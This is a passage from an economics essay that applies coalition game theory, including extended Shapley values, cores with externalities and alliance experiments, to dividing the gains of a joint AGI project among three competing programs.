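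One of their illustrations sets α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, which gives limits of 0.5 and 1, and sets the effective hazard at 0.9. A firm with a small lead would earn 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit if it paced until a rival that never slows down caught up, and then raced again. It would earn 0.3448 by racing from the start, so it races, although two firms level at the threshold would both do better by pacing.

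Fudenberg and Koh model only two firms and no mergers, and they do not draw the inferences made here about an outsider. A merger that strengthens a rival hurts the outsider through β. If the merger also turned a race into pacing, the outsider would be safer, and that benefit could easily outweigh the harm. Having fewer rivals to watch might help bring about pacing. When firms can keep new models secret for some time before deploying them, pacing is harder to maintain in the middle range, because a firm can build up a lead before anyone notices. If the hazard also has a ceiling below the upper limit, pacing lasts only if the delay before deployment is short enough.

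The middle range also creates a difficulty for partition functions. If racing and pacing are both equilibria, A has two possible worths against the same merged rival, one for each equilibrium. To determine A's worth, one then has to know both how the outsiders have organized and whether the two sides trust each other.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* has a related result, that two states would choose a moratorium on superintelligence out of self-interest once losing control of it would do them enough harm. The paper's formulas imply two thresholds for equally capable states if the winner takes everything and there is little doubt about what building superintelligence requires. If its rival pauses, a state does best to pause when that harm is more than 1.6 times the value of a safe win. If its rival races, the harm must be more than 8.9 times that value. Between these thresholds, the states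 may both pause or both race.

If one state has a substantial lead, the thresholds move apart. With a gap of 0.2 on the model's scale, the leader pauses even against a racing rival once the cost passes 1.4. The other state does not join the pause until the cost passes 3.6, because a leader that has paused is easier to overtake. The paper conjectures, citing Armstrong and colleagues, that more players would make a moratorium harder to achieve. If that is correct, mergers should help by reducing the number of players. Yet merging B and C would also make them A's equal, and the paper finds that nearly equal states are the most likely to be locked into a race.

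### Allies who cannot bind each other

The analysis so far has treated the merged program as a single player. Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that groups often fail to act together because each member prefers to leave the effort to the others. A tradition going back to Ronald Coase holds that people who can bargain freely will reach an efficient agreement, and the usual assumption that coalitions are superadditive relies on this view. In *Olson vs. Coase*, the working paper for their 2003 article, Esteban and Sákovics (2002) compare the two views in a three-player contest.

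Three players compete for a prize worth 1. Each chooses an effort r, which reduces its payoff by r²/2. If all three are equally powerful and fight separately, a player's chance of winning is its share of the total effort. If two of them form an alliance, they first fight the third player together. Their joint chance of winning is their joint share of the effort, but each still chooses its own effort. If they win, they fight each other for the prize.

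In that last fight, each ally has an even chance of winning 1 and exerts an effort of 0.5, which reduces its payoff by 0.125. Defeating the outsider is therefore worth only 0.375 to each ally, while the outsider still stands to gain the full 1. Any extra effort by an ally against the outsider also helps its partner as much as itself. Each ally therefore exerts 0.216, less than half of the 0.471 it would exert without an alliance. The outsider exerts 0.499, slightly more than before, and wins 54% of the time instead of 33%.

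The table gives these payoffs and two variations. Esteban and Sákovics solve the first two cases. The other two follow from the same equations under different assumptions about what the allies can agree on.

| Arrangement | Chance that one of the two allies wins | Payoff to each ally | Payoff to the outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alliance | 0.667 | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| Allies choose effort separately, then fight over the prize | 0.464 | 0.151 | 0.412 |
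| Allies choose effort separately, then share the prize equally | 0.500 | 0.219 | 0.375 |
| Allies agree on both effort and equal shares | 0.586 | 0.232 | 0.293 |

Without binding agreements, the alliance nearly doubles its opponent's payoff, which is a positive externality. It also lowers the allies' combined payoff from 0.444 to 0.301, so the game isn't superadditive. An agreement to share the prize removes most of this loss, but the allies still do slightly worse than on their own. They gain only if they can also bind each other to a level of effort.

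The outsider gains even then. Players who fight separately spend effort against each other as well as against the outsider, and they stop fighting each other when they unite. Similarly, members of a cartel of identical firms hold back output, which leaves more of the market to a seller outside the cartel.

Esteban and Sákovics calculated payoffs numerically for players of unequal power and found no distribution of power in which two players would both want to ally. The outsider always gained from an alliance. They also considered two equally powerful players with similar aims, so that each got something from the other's victory. An alliance still made both worse off unless their aims were identical, in which case it made no difference.

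Alliances can form in other models, most of which give the allies more power to commit themselves or leave them less to decide. Skaperdas found that increasing returns lead two of three players to ally, and Guofu Tan and Ruqu Wang found something similar in 1999, but both results treat each player's effort as fixed, so no one can shirk. Alliances can also form in three models from 2001 and 2002, by Baik and Lee, Bloch and colleagues, and Noh, in which players choose their effort but victorious allies cannot fight each other. In an earlier paper, Esteban and Sákovics let allies divide the prize peacefully, in proportion to what each could expect from fighting over it, and found that alliances could then form, at least against a much weaker outsider.

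The three-program race belongs with the fixed-effort models, since a merged program always uses all its members' compute. Suppose instead that B and C merge but contribute only k of their 2 units. A is then worth 60 × 4/(4 + k²). This is 30 if they contribute everything, but 48 if they contribute half, which is more than the 40 that A gets against two separate rivals. The merger hurts A only if B and C contribute more than 1.41 of their 2 units, or 71%. A merger of A and B hurts C only if they contribute more than 2.24 of their 3 units, or 75%.

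Whether members of a real project would hold back this much depends on what they contribute. A member would find it hard to withdraw chips from a shared data center unnoticed. It could more easily keep its best researchers in its own laboratory or withhold a method discovered there.

### Alliances in the laboratory

States and firms often form alliances, although alliances would be rare if allies behaved as this theory predicts. Economists call this the alliance puzzle. In *Brothers in arms*, Ke, Konrad and Morath (2013) looked for an explanation in an experiment with 240 students in Munich.

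In the main treatments, players A and B fought as allies against player C for a prize of 450 points. Each side's chance of winning was its share of the total effort, and each unit of effort cost one point. Victorious allies split the prize equally in one treatment and fought a second contest for all of it in another. The students played 12 rounds, and the computer changed their partners and opponents after each one. Another group fought ordinary two-player contests, so Ke and colleagues could compare former allies with strangers.

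At this price for effort, theory predicts that an alliance doesn't help its members and can hurt them. Three players fighting separately would expect 50 points each. Two allies who share the prize equally also expect 50 each, while their opponent's expected payoff rises to 200. If the allies will have to fight each other over the prize, they expect 13.5 each and their opponent expects 288.

The students fought much harder than this. The table shows average effort in the last six rounds as a share of the prize.

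| Treatment | Both allies together, predicted | Both allies together, observed | Single player, predicted | Single player, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allies share equally | 11% | 33% | 22% | 31% |
| Allies fight over the prize | 4% | 30% | 16% | 37% |

Contest experiments usually find more effort than predicted, but here the allies exceeded the prediction by far more than their opponents did. When allies shared the prize equally, the two sides had nearly even chances of winning, and at these average efforts the single player could expect about 80 points rather than 200. The prospect of a later fight between allies did not significantly change what they contributed, even though 48% of those who faced one said afterward that they had tried to let their partner do the work, compared with about 32% of those who shared equally. Former allies spent as much against each other as strangers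 did.

The journal version of *Brothers in arms* (2013) reports different results on both points. Allies who expected to fight over the prize contributed less than allies who would share it peacefully, and former allies fought each other harder than strangers did. The evidence that allies hold back because they expect a quarrel is therefore less secure than the evidence that they do quarrel. The Max Planck Society's *Once the conflict is over, solidarity in alliances goes out of the window*, an account of this research for general readers, concludes that allies should agree on how to divide the prize before the contest begins.

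The experiment also can't show whether the alliance helped or hurt player C, the outsider, because it had no treatment in which three players fought separately. The allies contributed much more than predicted, so C probably gained much less than in theory and may have gained nothing. The students also couldn't choose whether to form an alliance, and people who choose their partners might behave differently.

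A companion experiment, reported in *Alliances in the Shadow of Conflict* (Ke, Konrad and Morath, 2013), did let victorious allies decide whether to fight each other. They were more likely to fight if the peaceful division gave them unequal shares, and because they expected this, they were less successful against the outside opponent. If an unequal division weakens a coalition, its worth depends on how it shares the prize, which is awkward for any method that fixes the worth before dividing it. A and B, for example, may not be worth 54 together if B resents A's larger share.

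A program could also avoid a contest by paying its rival to stay out. Kimbrough and Sheremeta (2013), in *Side-Payments and the Costs of Conflict*, tested this with 104 American undergraduates. Pairs of students competed for a prize of 60 in a contest of the same kind, where theory predicts that each will spend 15 and earn 15 on average. In two of the three treatments, one student could first offer the other a payment. If offers were binding, anyone who accepted had to give up the prize, so theory predicts that an offer of 15 will be just enough and that there will be no fights. If offers were not binding, the recipient could take the money and fight anyway, so theory predicts that nobody will offer anything.

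| Treatment | Predicted joint earnings | Actual joint earnings | Pairs that avoided a fight |
|---|---|---|---|
| No side payments | 30 | 1.4 | none |
| Non-binding offers | 30 | 18.7 | 14% |
| Binding offers | 60 | 42.8 | 68% |

Binding offers did most to prevent fights, but responders still rejected about 30% of them (32.5% in the detailed results). Offers averaged 26.2, and even the rejected ones averaged 23.3, far more than the average of 3.5 earned by students who went on to fight. Students who made low offers also tended to reject the offers they received. Kimbrough and Sheremeta suggest that some people enjoy winning for its own sake, and that others refuse a division they consider unfair, particularly when chance alone decides who makes the offer.

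Non-binding offers worked better than expected. Students made one 68.5% of the time, and joint earnings rose mainly because those who fought spent less. The payment seems to have served partly as a signal of goodwill, since students spent less on fights after a responder accepted an offer than after a rejection.

The worth of 100 for all three programs together assumes that they will unite whenever some way of dividing it makes each of them better off. In the laboratory, many people preferred an expensive fight to such a division. The stakes there were small, though, and governments or companies might think harder before turning down a good offer.

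## How can the Shapley value be rebuilt when outsiders matter?

Suppose programs A, B and C agree to run a joint project and divide its worth of 100 according to what each contributes. The Shapley formula gives A a share of 41.33 + v(A)/3 − v(B)/6 − v(C)/6, but v(A), v(B) and v(C) each still have two candidate values. Roger Myerson proposed a way around this problem in 1977, and economists have since proposed at least seven others. An extended Shapley value is any rule for partition functions that equals the Shapley value when there are no externalities. The extended values described here all divide the full worth of the grand coalition, but in different shares.

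### What does a coalition lose when a player leaves?

The Shapley value averages a player's marginal contributions, but with externalities a marginal contribution depends on where the player goes after leaving a coalition. For example, the pair AB is worth 54 against C. If A leaves and works alone, B is left with 10, so A contributed 44 to the pair. If A leaves and joins C, B is left with 6, so A's contribution appears to be 48.

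De Clippel and Serrano split the 48 into two parts. The 44 is A's intrinsic marginal contribution, which is what B loses because A has gone. The remaining 4 is an externality effect, which B loses because A has strengthened a rival. In general, when player i leaves coalition S in partition P and joins another coalition T,

intrinsic contribution = v(S, P) − v(S without i, when i is alone)

externality effect = v(S without i, when i is alone) − v(S without i, when i is in T)

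and all other coalitions stay as they were.

Without externalities, the Shapley value is the only efficient and symmetric rule that meets Young's condition, that a player's share depends only on its marginal contributions. De Clippel and Serrano tried the weakest version of this condition for partition functions, which lets a player's share depend on the total effect of every possible move. Many efficient and symmetric rules meet this version. For any number p, one can set v(A) = 30p + 40(1 − p), treat B and C in the same way and apply the Shapley formula. One can also add transfers, in which each player receives an amount taken equally from the other two. This amount can be any function of the externality the player faces, so the rule doesn't have to be linear.

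In *The Shapley Axiomatization for Values in Partition Function Games*, Skibski, Michalak and Wooldridge (2018) assign a probability to each place a departing player could go, and define the player's marginal contribution as the average loss over all of them. Once these probabilities are chosen, Shapley's four axioms determine exactly one value.

### From two worths to one

Most extended values follow a recipe that Macho-Stadler and colleagues call the average approach. For each coalition S, choose a weight α(S, P) for every partition P that contains S, so that the weights add up to 1. The average worth of S is then

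ṽ(S) = Σ α(S, P) v(S, P)

where the sum runs over those partitions. This gives each coalition a single number, so ṽ is an ordinary characteristic function and the Shapley formula applies to it.

Four of the best-known values differ only in their weights. The externality-free value puts all the weight on the partition in which outsiders are separate. Pham Do and Norde proposed it, and de Clippel and Serrano gave it its name. McQuillin (2008), in *The extended and generalized Shapley value*, put all the weight on the partition in which outsiders are united. Albizuri, Arin and Rubio took a plain average in 2005, with equal weights for all partitions. Macho-Stadler, Pérez-Castrillo and Wettstein proposed the following weights in 2007, and their value is known as the MPW value:

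α(S, P) = product of (|T| − 1)! over all outside coalitions T, divided by (n − |S|)!

Three outsiders can organize in five ways. All three can unite, two can pair up and leave the third alone (in three ways), or all three can stay separate.

| Value | Weight on all united | Weight on each pair with one left out | Weight on all separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Externality-free | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| McQuillin | 1 | 0 | 0 |
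| Plain average | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| MPW | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

In the three-program race, a single program has only two outsiders, which can be partitioned in two ways. The plain average and the MPW value both weight each partition by 1/2, so they give the same result.

| Value | Worth used for A | Worth used for B and for C | Share of A | Share of B and of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Externality-free | 40 | 10 | 51.33 | 24.33 |
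| Plain average and MPW | 35 | 8 | 50.33 | 24.83 |
| McQuillin | 30 | 6 | 49.33 | 25.33 |

If p is the weight on united outsiders, A's share is 51.33 − 2p, and B and C each get 24.33 + p, so A prefers rules that treat outsiders as separate, while B and C prefer rules that treat them as united.

### When does the choice matter?

The choice moves only 2 points out of 100, although A's worth alone varies by 10. To see why, write L_A for what A loses when B and C merge, and L_B and L_C for what B and C lose when the other two merge. Here L_A is 10, and L_B and L_C are 4 each. Switching from the externality-free value to McQuillin's lowers v(A) by L_A, v(B) by L_B and v(C) by L_C. In the Shapley formula for A, v(A) has a coefficient of 1/3, and v(B) and v(C) have coefficients of −1/6. Therefore

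A's externality-free share − A's McQuillin share = L_A/3 − (L_B + L_C)/6

which is 3.33 − 1.33 = 2. A loses 3.33 because it would do worse alone, but recovers 1.33 because B and C would also do worse alone.

If all three programs lose the same amount, the terms cancel. This would happen if the prize had a 0.48 chance of surviving a three-way race and a 0.6 chance of surviving a two-way race. A merger of its rivals would then lower each program's worth by 2, from 32 to 30 for A and from 8 to 6 for B or C, and all the values in the table would give A 49.33. A player's share therefore depends on how exposed it is compared with the others, and even a large externality makes no difference if it would lower every player's worth by the same amount.

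The advantage of size matters more. If strength were the cube of compute instead of the square, A would be worth 48 against separate rivals and 30 against united ones, a loss of 18. B and C would each fall from 6 to 2.14 when the other two merged. A would then receive 56.6 under the externality-free value and 51.9 under McQuillin's, a gap of 18/3 − 7.71/6, or about 4.7 points. At still higher powers the gap rises toward 10. If strength were equal to compute, there would be no externalities and every extended value would give A 43.3. The members of a joint project could therefore disagree about A's share even if they agreed on everything except how steep the returns to compute are.

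### How far can externalities move a share?

De Clippel and Serrano showed that efficiency, symmetry and monotonicity confine each player's share to a range that doesn't depend on any choice of weights, though they don't determine the share exactly. Monotonicity means that if a player's marginal contributions are at least as large in one game as in another, wherever the player might go after leaving a coalition, its share must be at least as large too.

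A's share is lowest under its most pessimistic expectations, which value A at 30 and B and C at 10 each: 41.33 + 10 − 3.33 = 48. Its share is highest, at 52.67, under its most optimistic expectations, which value A at 40 and B and C at 6 each. The shares of B and C each range from 23 to 26.67. De Clippel and Serrano treat the externality-free value as a reference point and the distance to each limit as the largest reward or charge that externalities can justify. By this standard, A could receive at most 1.33 more or 3.33 less than its externality-free share of 51.33.

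Myerson's value gives A 47.33, which is below the range. For three players, his formula is equivalent to the usual recipe with a weight of 2 on united outsiders and −1 on separate ones, so A's worth is 2 × 30 − 40 = 20. The negative weight means that A's share falls as its worth in the three-way race rises. If that worth rose from 40 to 43, A's share would fall by 1.

McQuillin gives an example of the same fault. Three players together are worth 1, and any smaller coalition is worth nothing, so each player should get 1/3. Now suppose player b would lose 1 if all three stayed separate. This can only weaken b's position, but Myerson's value raises b's share to 2/3 and gives the other two 1/6 each.

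Negative weights can also be large. *Complexity of Computing the Shapley Value in Games with Externalities* (Skibski, 2019) lists the weights for a coalition of two players with four outsiders. The pair's worth when the four outsiders all act alone has a weight of 1/30 in each member's share under the externality-free value and −0.8 under Myerson's value.

The first problem is Myerson's definition of a dummy, a player who should receive nothing. Macho-Stadler and colleagues illustrate it with two games in which the three players together are worth 1. In the first, player 1 is also worth 1 alone, but only if players 2 and 3 are together. All other worths are 0. Players 2 and 3 count as dummies under Myerson's definition, although they could reduce player 1's earnings to 0 by splitting up. In the second, player 1 earns 1 alone only if players 2 and 3 are apart. Players 2 and 3 then don't count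 as dummies, and player 1 gets nothing instead.

| Value | Share of player 1 if 2 and 3 have to be together | Share of player 1 if 2 and 3 have to be apart |
|---|---|---|
| Myerson | 1 | 0 |
| Externality-free | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| McQuillin | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Plain average and MPW | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Later authors mostly use a stricter definition, under which a player is a dummy only if it earns nothing alone and no coalition's worth changes when it moves. Macho-Stadler, Pérez-Castrillo and Wettstein also added an axiom of similar influence, which requires players 2 and 3 to receive the same in both games. These players have the same power over player 1 in each game, and it shouldn't matter whether they use it by joining together or by separating. The axiom rules out Myerson's value, McQuillin's value and the externality-free value.

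### Should outsiders count as separate or united?

De Clippel and Serrano argue for the externality-free value on the ground that a player's share should depend only on its intrinsic contributions. It is the only efficient and symmetric rule that meets this condition. Under it, A's share does not depend on what A earns alone against a united BC, even though that amount is one of A's intrinsic contributions. The amount is not part of any intrinsic contribution of B or C, so their shares cannot depend on it, and because the three shares must add up to 100, A's share can't either.

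The externality-free value ignores some real bargaining power. De Clippel and Serrano consider three players who can produce a public good. Players 1 and 2 are worth 12 together, 1 and 3 are worth 13, 2 and 3 are worth 14, and all three are worth 24. Nobody earns anything if all stay separate. In one version, only player 1 can enjoy the good without helping to produce it, and gets 9 if players 2 and 3 produce it together. The externality-free value divides the 24 into 7.5, 8 and 8.5, just as it would if player 1 could not free-ride. McQuillin's value gives player 1 10.5, the most that monotonicity allows, and leaves 6.5 and 7 for the others. If all three players could free-ride for 9, both rules would give 7.5, 8 and 8.5, because the players would all have the same opportunity.

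The externality-free value is more plausible as a standard of fairness than as a forecast. One can reasonably say that player 1 shouldn't be rewarded for threatening to free-ride, but player 1 would probably mention the possibility in a negotiation. Economists have also used the value in applied work. Macho-Stadler and colleagues cite a study that used it to divide the benefits of cooperation in a herring fishery among Norway, Russia and the other fishing countries.

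McQuillin argued for united outsiders in a different way. Players may already be in groups when they begin negotiating, and an established extension of the Shapley value treats each group as one player. When there are only two groups, each gets what it could earn without the other plus half of the surplus. If A negotiates with BC, each side gets 30 + 20 = 50. If AB negotiates with C, AB gets 74 and C gets 26. Likewise, if AC negotiates with B, AC gets 74 and B gets 26. Together with the shares of three separate programs, these outcomes form a new partition function that describes what each coalition can expect from bargaining.

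McQuillin requires that applying the value again to this new partition function leave the result unchanged, because the problem has already been solved. The externality-free value lacks this property, which he calls recursion. It gives A 51.33 the first time, 50.33 when applied to its own result, and then 49.83, halving the distance to 49.33 each round. McQuillin's value gives A 49.33 every time. He proved that it is the only recursive value that satisfies the usual axioms and never lowers a player's share when a coalition containing that player becomes worth more. The earlier values with an explicit formula all converge to his when applied repeatedly.

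Recursion has a serious drawback, since it excludes every worth except those a coalition earns when all outsiders are united. McQuillin says his theorem could be read as an impossibility result, showing that no recursive value can use everything in the partition function. His argument also depends on treating groups as single players in bargaining, so someone who rejects that step has no reason to accept the rest.

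Bargaining models can produce either value, so they don't settle the question. Ju and Wettstein (2025), in *Bidding with Coalitional Externalities*, designed procedures for both. The players first bid for the right to propose by offering each other payments. The winner pays what it bid and proposes a division of the grand coalition's worth. If anyone refuses, the proposer waits while the others go through the same procedure without it.

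The value depends on what a rejected proposer can do next. In one version, the rejected proposer stays alone until the others reach an agreement, and can then offer to buy out their leader. The equilibrium shares match the externality-free value. In another version, several rejected proposers can form a coalition, and the equilibrium shares match McQuillin's value. Ju and Wettstein compare this to a politician who quits a party and founds a new one with loyal followers. A third model, the deadline bargaining game of McQuillin and Sugden, also leads to McQuillin's value when externalities are negative, as they are in the AGI race.

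Programs left out of an AGI project could join forces, so Ju and Wettstein's second version fits better. But if regulators or mutual distrust prevented this, the first version would describe them better.

### Outsiders who meet by chance

A compromise is to treat the organization of outsiders as random. The MPW weights follow from the Chinese restaurant process, which Casajus, Funaki and Huettner (2024) describe in *Random partitions, potential, value, and externalities*. Players enter a restaurant one at a time. Each newcomer either sits next to one of the players already there or takes an empty table, and all of these options are equally likely. The players at the same table form a coalition.

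With three outsiders, the second joins the first with probability 1/2. The third is equally likely to sit next to the first, next to the second, or alone, so if the first two are together, it joins them with probability 2/3. All three unite with probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. They all sit alone with probability 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, and the same calculation gives 1/6 for each pair with one left out. Newcomers are more likely to join larger groups because there are more members to sit next to.

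The plain average is simpler, but its weights change a great deal with the number of players. Suppose one of the nine founding countries in Forethought's proposal left. The other eight could form coalitions in 4,140 ways, so the plain average would give the partition in which they all stay together a weight of 1/4,140, compared with an MPW weight of 1/8. Eight countries that have just agreed to run a joint project are surely more likely than 1 in 4,140 to stay together.

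The plain average can also give a negative share to a participant who makes no difference. Suppose the race has a fourth participant, D, who has no compute, poses no danger and makes no difference to any coalition it joins or leaves. If A is alone, B and C are together in two of the five ways in which B, C and D can organize, so the plain average puts A's worth at 0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 40 = 36. If D joins A, only B and C are left outside, and the average falls to 35, so D seems to have made A weaker. The same happens when D joins B or C, and D ends up with a share of −0.15. Under the MPW weights, B and C are together half the time whether or not D joins A, so D gets nothing and the other shares are the same as they were without D.

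Casajus, Funaki and Huettner found a deeper reason for the restaurant's probabilities in the potential, a single number that summarizes a game. Hart and Mas-Colell showed in 1989 that every characteristic function has a potential, and that removing a player lowers it by exactly that player's Shapley value. The potential is also the total worth the players can expect if they form coalitions at random by the restaurant process.

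In the AGI race, all three programs unite with probability 1/3 and earn 100. Each of the other four partitions has probability 1/6 and a total worth of 60, so the potential is 33.33 + 40 = 73.33. To calculate the potential without A, we assume that A is equally likely to stay alone or join a program outside the coalition being valued. B on its own is then worth the average of 10 and 6, which is 8, and so is C. BC is still worth 30. B and C unite with probability 1/2 and are otherwise together worth 16, so the potential without A is 15 + 8 = 23. A's share under the MPW value is the difference between the two potentials, 50.33.

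With four or more players, other random processes also produce the right potential for games without externalities. Casajus, Funaki and Huettner showed that when there are externalities, only the restaurant process always gives nothing to a player without influence. This result is a strong argument for the MPW value, at least for anyone who wants the Shapley value to remain a contribution to a potential.

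*Balanced contributions, consistency, and value for games with externalities* (Casajus, Funaki and Huettner, 2025) adds an argument about fairness. Balanced contributions, a principle from Myerson's later work, requires that for any two players, each would lose the same amount if the other were removed. Without externalities, this principle and efficiency together single out the Shapley value, without additivity. The paper proves that with externalities, the same two requirements single out the MPW value. In the race, A's share would fall from 50.33 to 40.5 without B, and B's would fall from 24.83 to 15 without A, a loss of 9.83 in each case.

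But their proof uses the random process to decide what happens to the removed player. De Clippel and Serrano had already applied balanced contributions on the assumption that a player who leaves stays alone, and obtained the externality-free value. Under that assumption, A and B each lose 9.33 when the other leaves. Both versions satisfy balanced contributions and differ only in where they assume the removed player goes.

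*Sharing the surplus*, the paper that proposed the MPW value, presents international agreements as a natural use for it and illustrates the method by dividing the benefits of climate agreements. Macho-Stadler and colleagues also describe how bargaining through bidding can produce this value and other averages, with one design for negative externalities and another for positive ones.

### How hard are the shares to compute?

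The externality-free value and McQuillin's each use only one worth per coalition, so they need no more information than a characteristic function contains.

For large games, computer scientists replace the table of worths with a short list of logical rules, such as "add 5 if players 1 and 2 are together and player 3 is elsewhere". Skibski studied five extended values under two systems of such rules. McQuillin's value can be computed efficiently in both, and the externality-free value in one. Computing the MPW value, Myerson's value or a fifth value by Hu and Yang is #P-complete in both, which means it is as hard as counting all the solutions of a difficult puzzle. No efficient method is known for any #P-complete problem. All five values can be computed efficiently in a third system, called partition decision trees.

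Another option is to approximate the value, as Skibski, Michalak and Wooldridge do. They draw a random order of players and a random partition, record what each player adds, and average the results over many draws. The method works for any extended value that comes from their probabilities.

### Which partitions are credible?

Each of these rules sets its weights without regard to the worths. The MPW value gives the same weight to united rivals whether they would gain or lose by uniting. In the AGI race, any two programs would gain by uniting if the third left, but the externality-free value doesn't reflect this.

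Borm, Ju and Wettstein responded to this objection in *Rational bargaining in games with coalitional externalities* (2015). Their rational belief Shapley value derives each coalition's worth from what outsiders would want to do. As Macho-Stadler and colleagues explain, coalition S moves first and decides whether to stay together or split into smaller groups. It expects the outsiders to respond with the arrangement that gives them the largest total or, if there is a tie, the one that is worse for S. The Shapley formula is then applied to the resulting worths.

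Outsiders in the race always gain by uniting, so the rational belief value is the same as McQuillin's, and A gets 49.33. The two values can differ when a merger isn't credible. Suppose again that B and C cannot commit to a division of the prize, so that they are worth 18 together and 20 apart. A can then count on 40 if it leaves. If B or C leaves, it must still expect the other two to unite, so it is worth 6.

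| Value when B and C cannot commit | Share of A | Share of B and of C |
|---|---|---|
| McQuillin | 53.33 | 23.33 |
| Plain average and MPW | 54.33 | 22.83 |
| Externality-free | 55.33 | 22.33 |
| Rational belief | 56.00 | 22.00 |

None of the fixed weights can reproduce this result, because the rational belief value treats A's rivals as separate but B's and C's as united.

The drawback is that small changes in the worths can cause jumps in the shares. B and C prefer to unite once their joint worth exceeds 20, so a slight rise past that point lowers A's worth alone from 40 to 30 and its share from 56 to 52.67. B and C gain 1.67 each, which gives them an incentive to exaggerate how well they could work together. With fixed weights, they can gain only a little from a small exaggeration.

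The rational belief value also lets the outsiders choose whatever is best for them as a group. This is reasonable when there are two outsiders who can make side payments. With more than two, one may do better by staying out of a merger that would benefit the rest, so the arrangement with the largest total may never form.

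## What should a departing coalition expect the others to do?

An extended Shapley value divides the gains of a joint project among programs A, B and C, but it doesn't show whether one of them would do better by leaving. That question concerns the core, and with externalities the answer depends on how a departing coalition expects the others to reorganize. Any rule for predicting this gives each coalition a single worth, so each rule has its own core.

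### Four beliefs about the others

The oldest assumption is the worst case, that outsiders will do a departing coalition as much harm as they can. It leads to the alpha-core, which goes back to a 1959 paper by Aumann. In *Cores of games with positive externalities*, Chander (2010) points out that this core is often too large, because coalitions that expect to do so badly if they leave will accept almost any terms for staying.

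Hart and Kurz (1983), in *Endogenous Formation of Coalitions*, studied two milder reactions, the gamma and delta models. When some members leave a coalition, the remaining members separate in the gamma model and stay together in the delta model. In the 1990s, Parkash Chander and Henry Tulkens used the gamma model to define the gamma-core for countries that share a pollution problem. The gamma-core uses the singleton expectation, in which a departing coalition expects all the others to act separately, each in its own interest, so any harm they do to the coalition is incidental. The delta-core uses the merger expectation, in which the departing coalition expects all the others to unite.

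Write xᵢ for the share of player i. A division of the grand coalition's worth is in

- the gamma-core if the sum of xᵢ over S ≥ v(S, {S, all others separate})
- the delta-core if the sum of xᵢ over S ≥ v(S, {S, all others united})

for every coalition S smaller than the grand coalition.

The recursive core replaces the fixed forecast with a calculation. Chen-Ying Huang and Tomas Sjöström proposed it in 2003, and *A recursive core for partition function form games* (Kóczy, 2007) developed a similar concept. After a coalition S leaves, the remaining players play a smaller game among themselves, taking S as given. S uses the core of this smaller game to predict how they will organize, and therefore what S will be worth. But a coalition could leave the smaller game too, so its core has to be calculated the same way, starting with single-player games and working up to larger ones.

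Huang and Sjöström (2010), in *The Recursive Core for Non-Superadditive Games*, use an example about three political parties in a financial crisis to show how this differs from the worst case. The middle and right parties would lose 1 by governing together, and the left and right would lose 50. The middle party would also lose 1 if the left and right governed without it. If no parties form a government, a caretaker takes over and no party loses anything. Under the alpha-core, the middle party may stay in a losing government with the right, for fear that the left and right will otherwise govern together. The recursive core rules out this threat because the left and right would lose 50 by carrying it out, so the caretaker takes over.

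The recursive calculation can also fail. Suppose player 1 leaves a four-player game, and the other three are worth 6 together, 5 in any pair and nothing alone. However they divide the 6, some pair gets less than 5, so the smaller game has an empty core and there is no prediction of what the three will do. Huang and Sjöström then cannot give player 1 a worth, even if player 1 would get 5 whatever the others did. Kóczy lets a coalition in this position expect either the best or the worst of the possible arrangements, which gives an optimistic and a pessimistic recursive core. *The Core of a Partition Function Game* shows that both lie between the core for players who always expect the best and the core for players who always expect the worst.

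### The same belief in a treaty and in a race

Chander (2003), in *The γ-Core and Coalition Formation*, considers three identical countries. Each country's emissions raise its own output but harm all three. The payoffs below are multiplied by 24 to avoid fractions.

| How the countries organize | Payoffs |
|---|---|
| All separate | 0 each |
| Two cooperate, one does not | 3 for each partner, 9 for the outsider |
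| All cooperate | 8 each |

This game has positive externalities because an outsider benefits when the other two countries cut their emissions. A country that leaves the treaty gains 1 if the others continue without it and loses 8 if they abandon it too. Under the singleton expectation, every country can accept 8. Under the merger expectation, every country wants at least 9, or 27 in total, but the treaty is worth only 24, so no division is stable.

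These effects reverse in the AGI race. If A leaves, it is worth 40 if B and C separate and 30 if they unite, so the singleton expectation is the optimistic one and makes A more willing to leave.

Chander (2015), in *A Farsighted Stable Set for Partition Function Games*, proves the general result. With positive externalities, every division in the delta-core is also in the gamma-core, and with negative externalities the inclusion is reversed. This is because a coalition that would be worth less after leaving is easier to satisfy. Kóczy (2019), in *A bizonytalan kifizetésű kooperatív játékok kockázati magja*, derives many such relations from the single principle that the core grows as players become more cautious.

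The reversal has caused some confusion over names. Chander and Tulkens originally defended the singleton expectation as pessimistic, because a country that leaves a climate treaty does worst when the outsiders stay separate. Chander therefore wrote in 2003 that in games with negative externalities, the corresponding assumption behind gamma is that all the outsiders unite. On this reading, the "gamma-core" of an AGI race would use the merger expectation. The 2015 paper keeps gamma for separate outsiders in every game, and most authors do the same. Isa Hafalir avoided the problem by calling the two versions the s-core and the m-core, for singleton and merging.

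### How much must the joint project be worth?

The three-program example sets the worth of the united project at 100, because it assumes that the project is perfectly safe. Suppose instead that its worth is W. If the project had a 0.25 chance of destroying the prize, for instance, W would be 75. Under the singleton expectation, a stable division has to satisfy

x_A ≥ 40, x_B ≥ 10, x_C ≥ 10

x_A + x_B ≥ 54, x_A + x_C ≥ 54, x_B + x_C ≥ 30

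x_A + x_B + x_C = W

A needs 40 and the pair BC needs 30, so W must be at least 70. A total of 70 is enough, because giving 40 to A and 15 each to B and C meets every condition.

Under the merger expectation, the first line becomes

x_A ≥ 30, x_B ≥ 6, x_C ≥ 6

and the rest stays the same. The most demanding conditions are now those for the pairs. Adding them up counts each program twice, so 2W ≥ 54 + 54 + 30 = 138, and W must be at least 69. At exactly 69, the only stable division is 39 for A and 15 each for B and C.

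The two thresholds are so close that the belief hardly matters here. It matters more if strength is the cube of compute, because A would then lose more if its rivals merged.

| | Strength = compute squared | Strength = compute cubed |
|---|---|---|
| A against separate or united rivals | 40 or 30 | 48 or 30 |
| B or C against separate or united rivals | 10 or 6 | 6 or 2.1 |
| AB or AC | 54 | 57.9 |
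| BC | 30 | 30 |
| Smallest W under the singleton expectation | 40 + 30 = 70 | 48 + 30 = 78 |
| Smallest W under the merger expectation | (54 + 54 + 30)/2 = 69 | (57.9 + 57.9 + 30)/2 = 72.9 |

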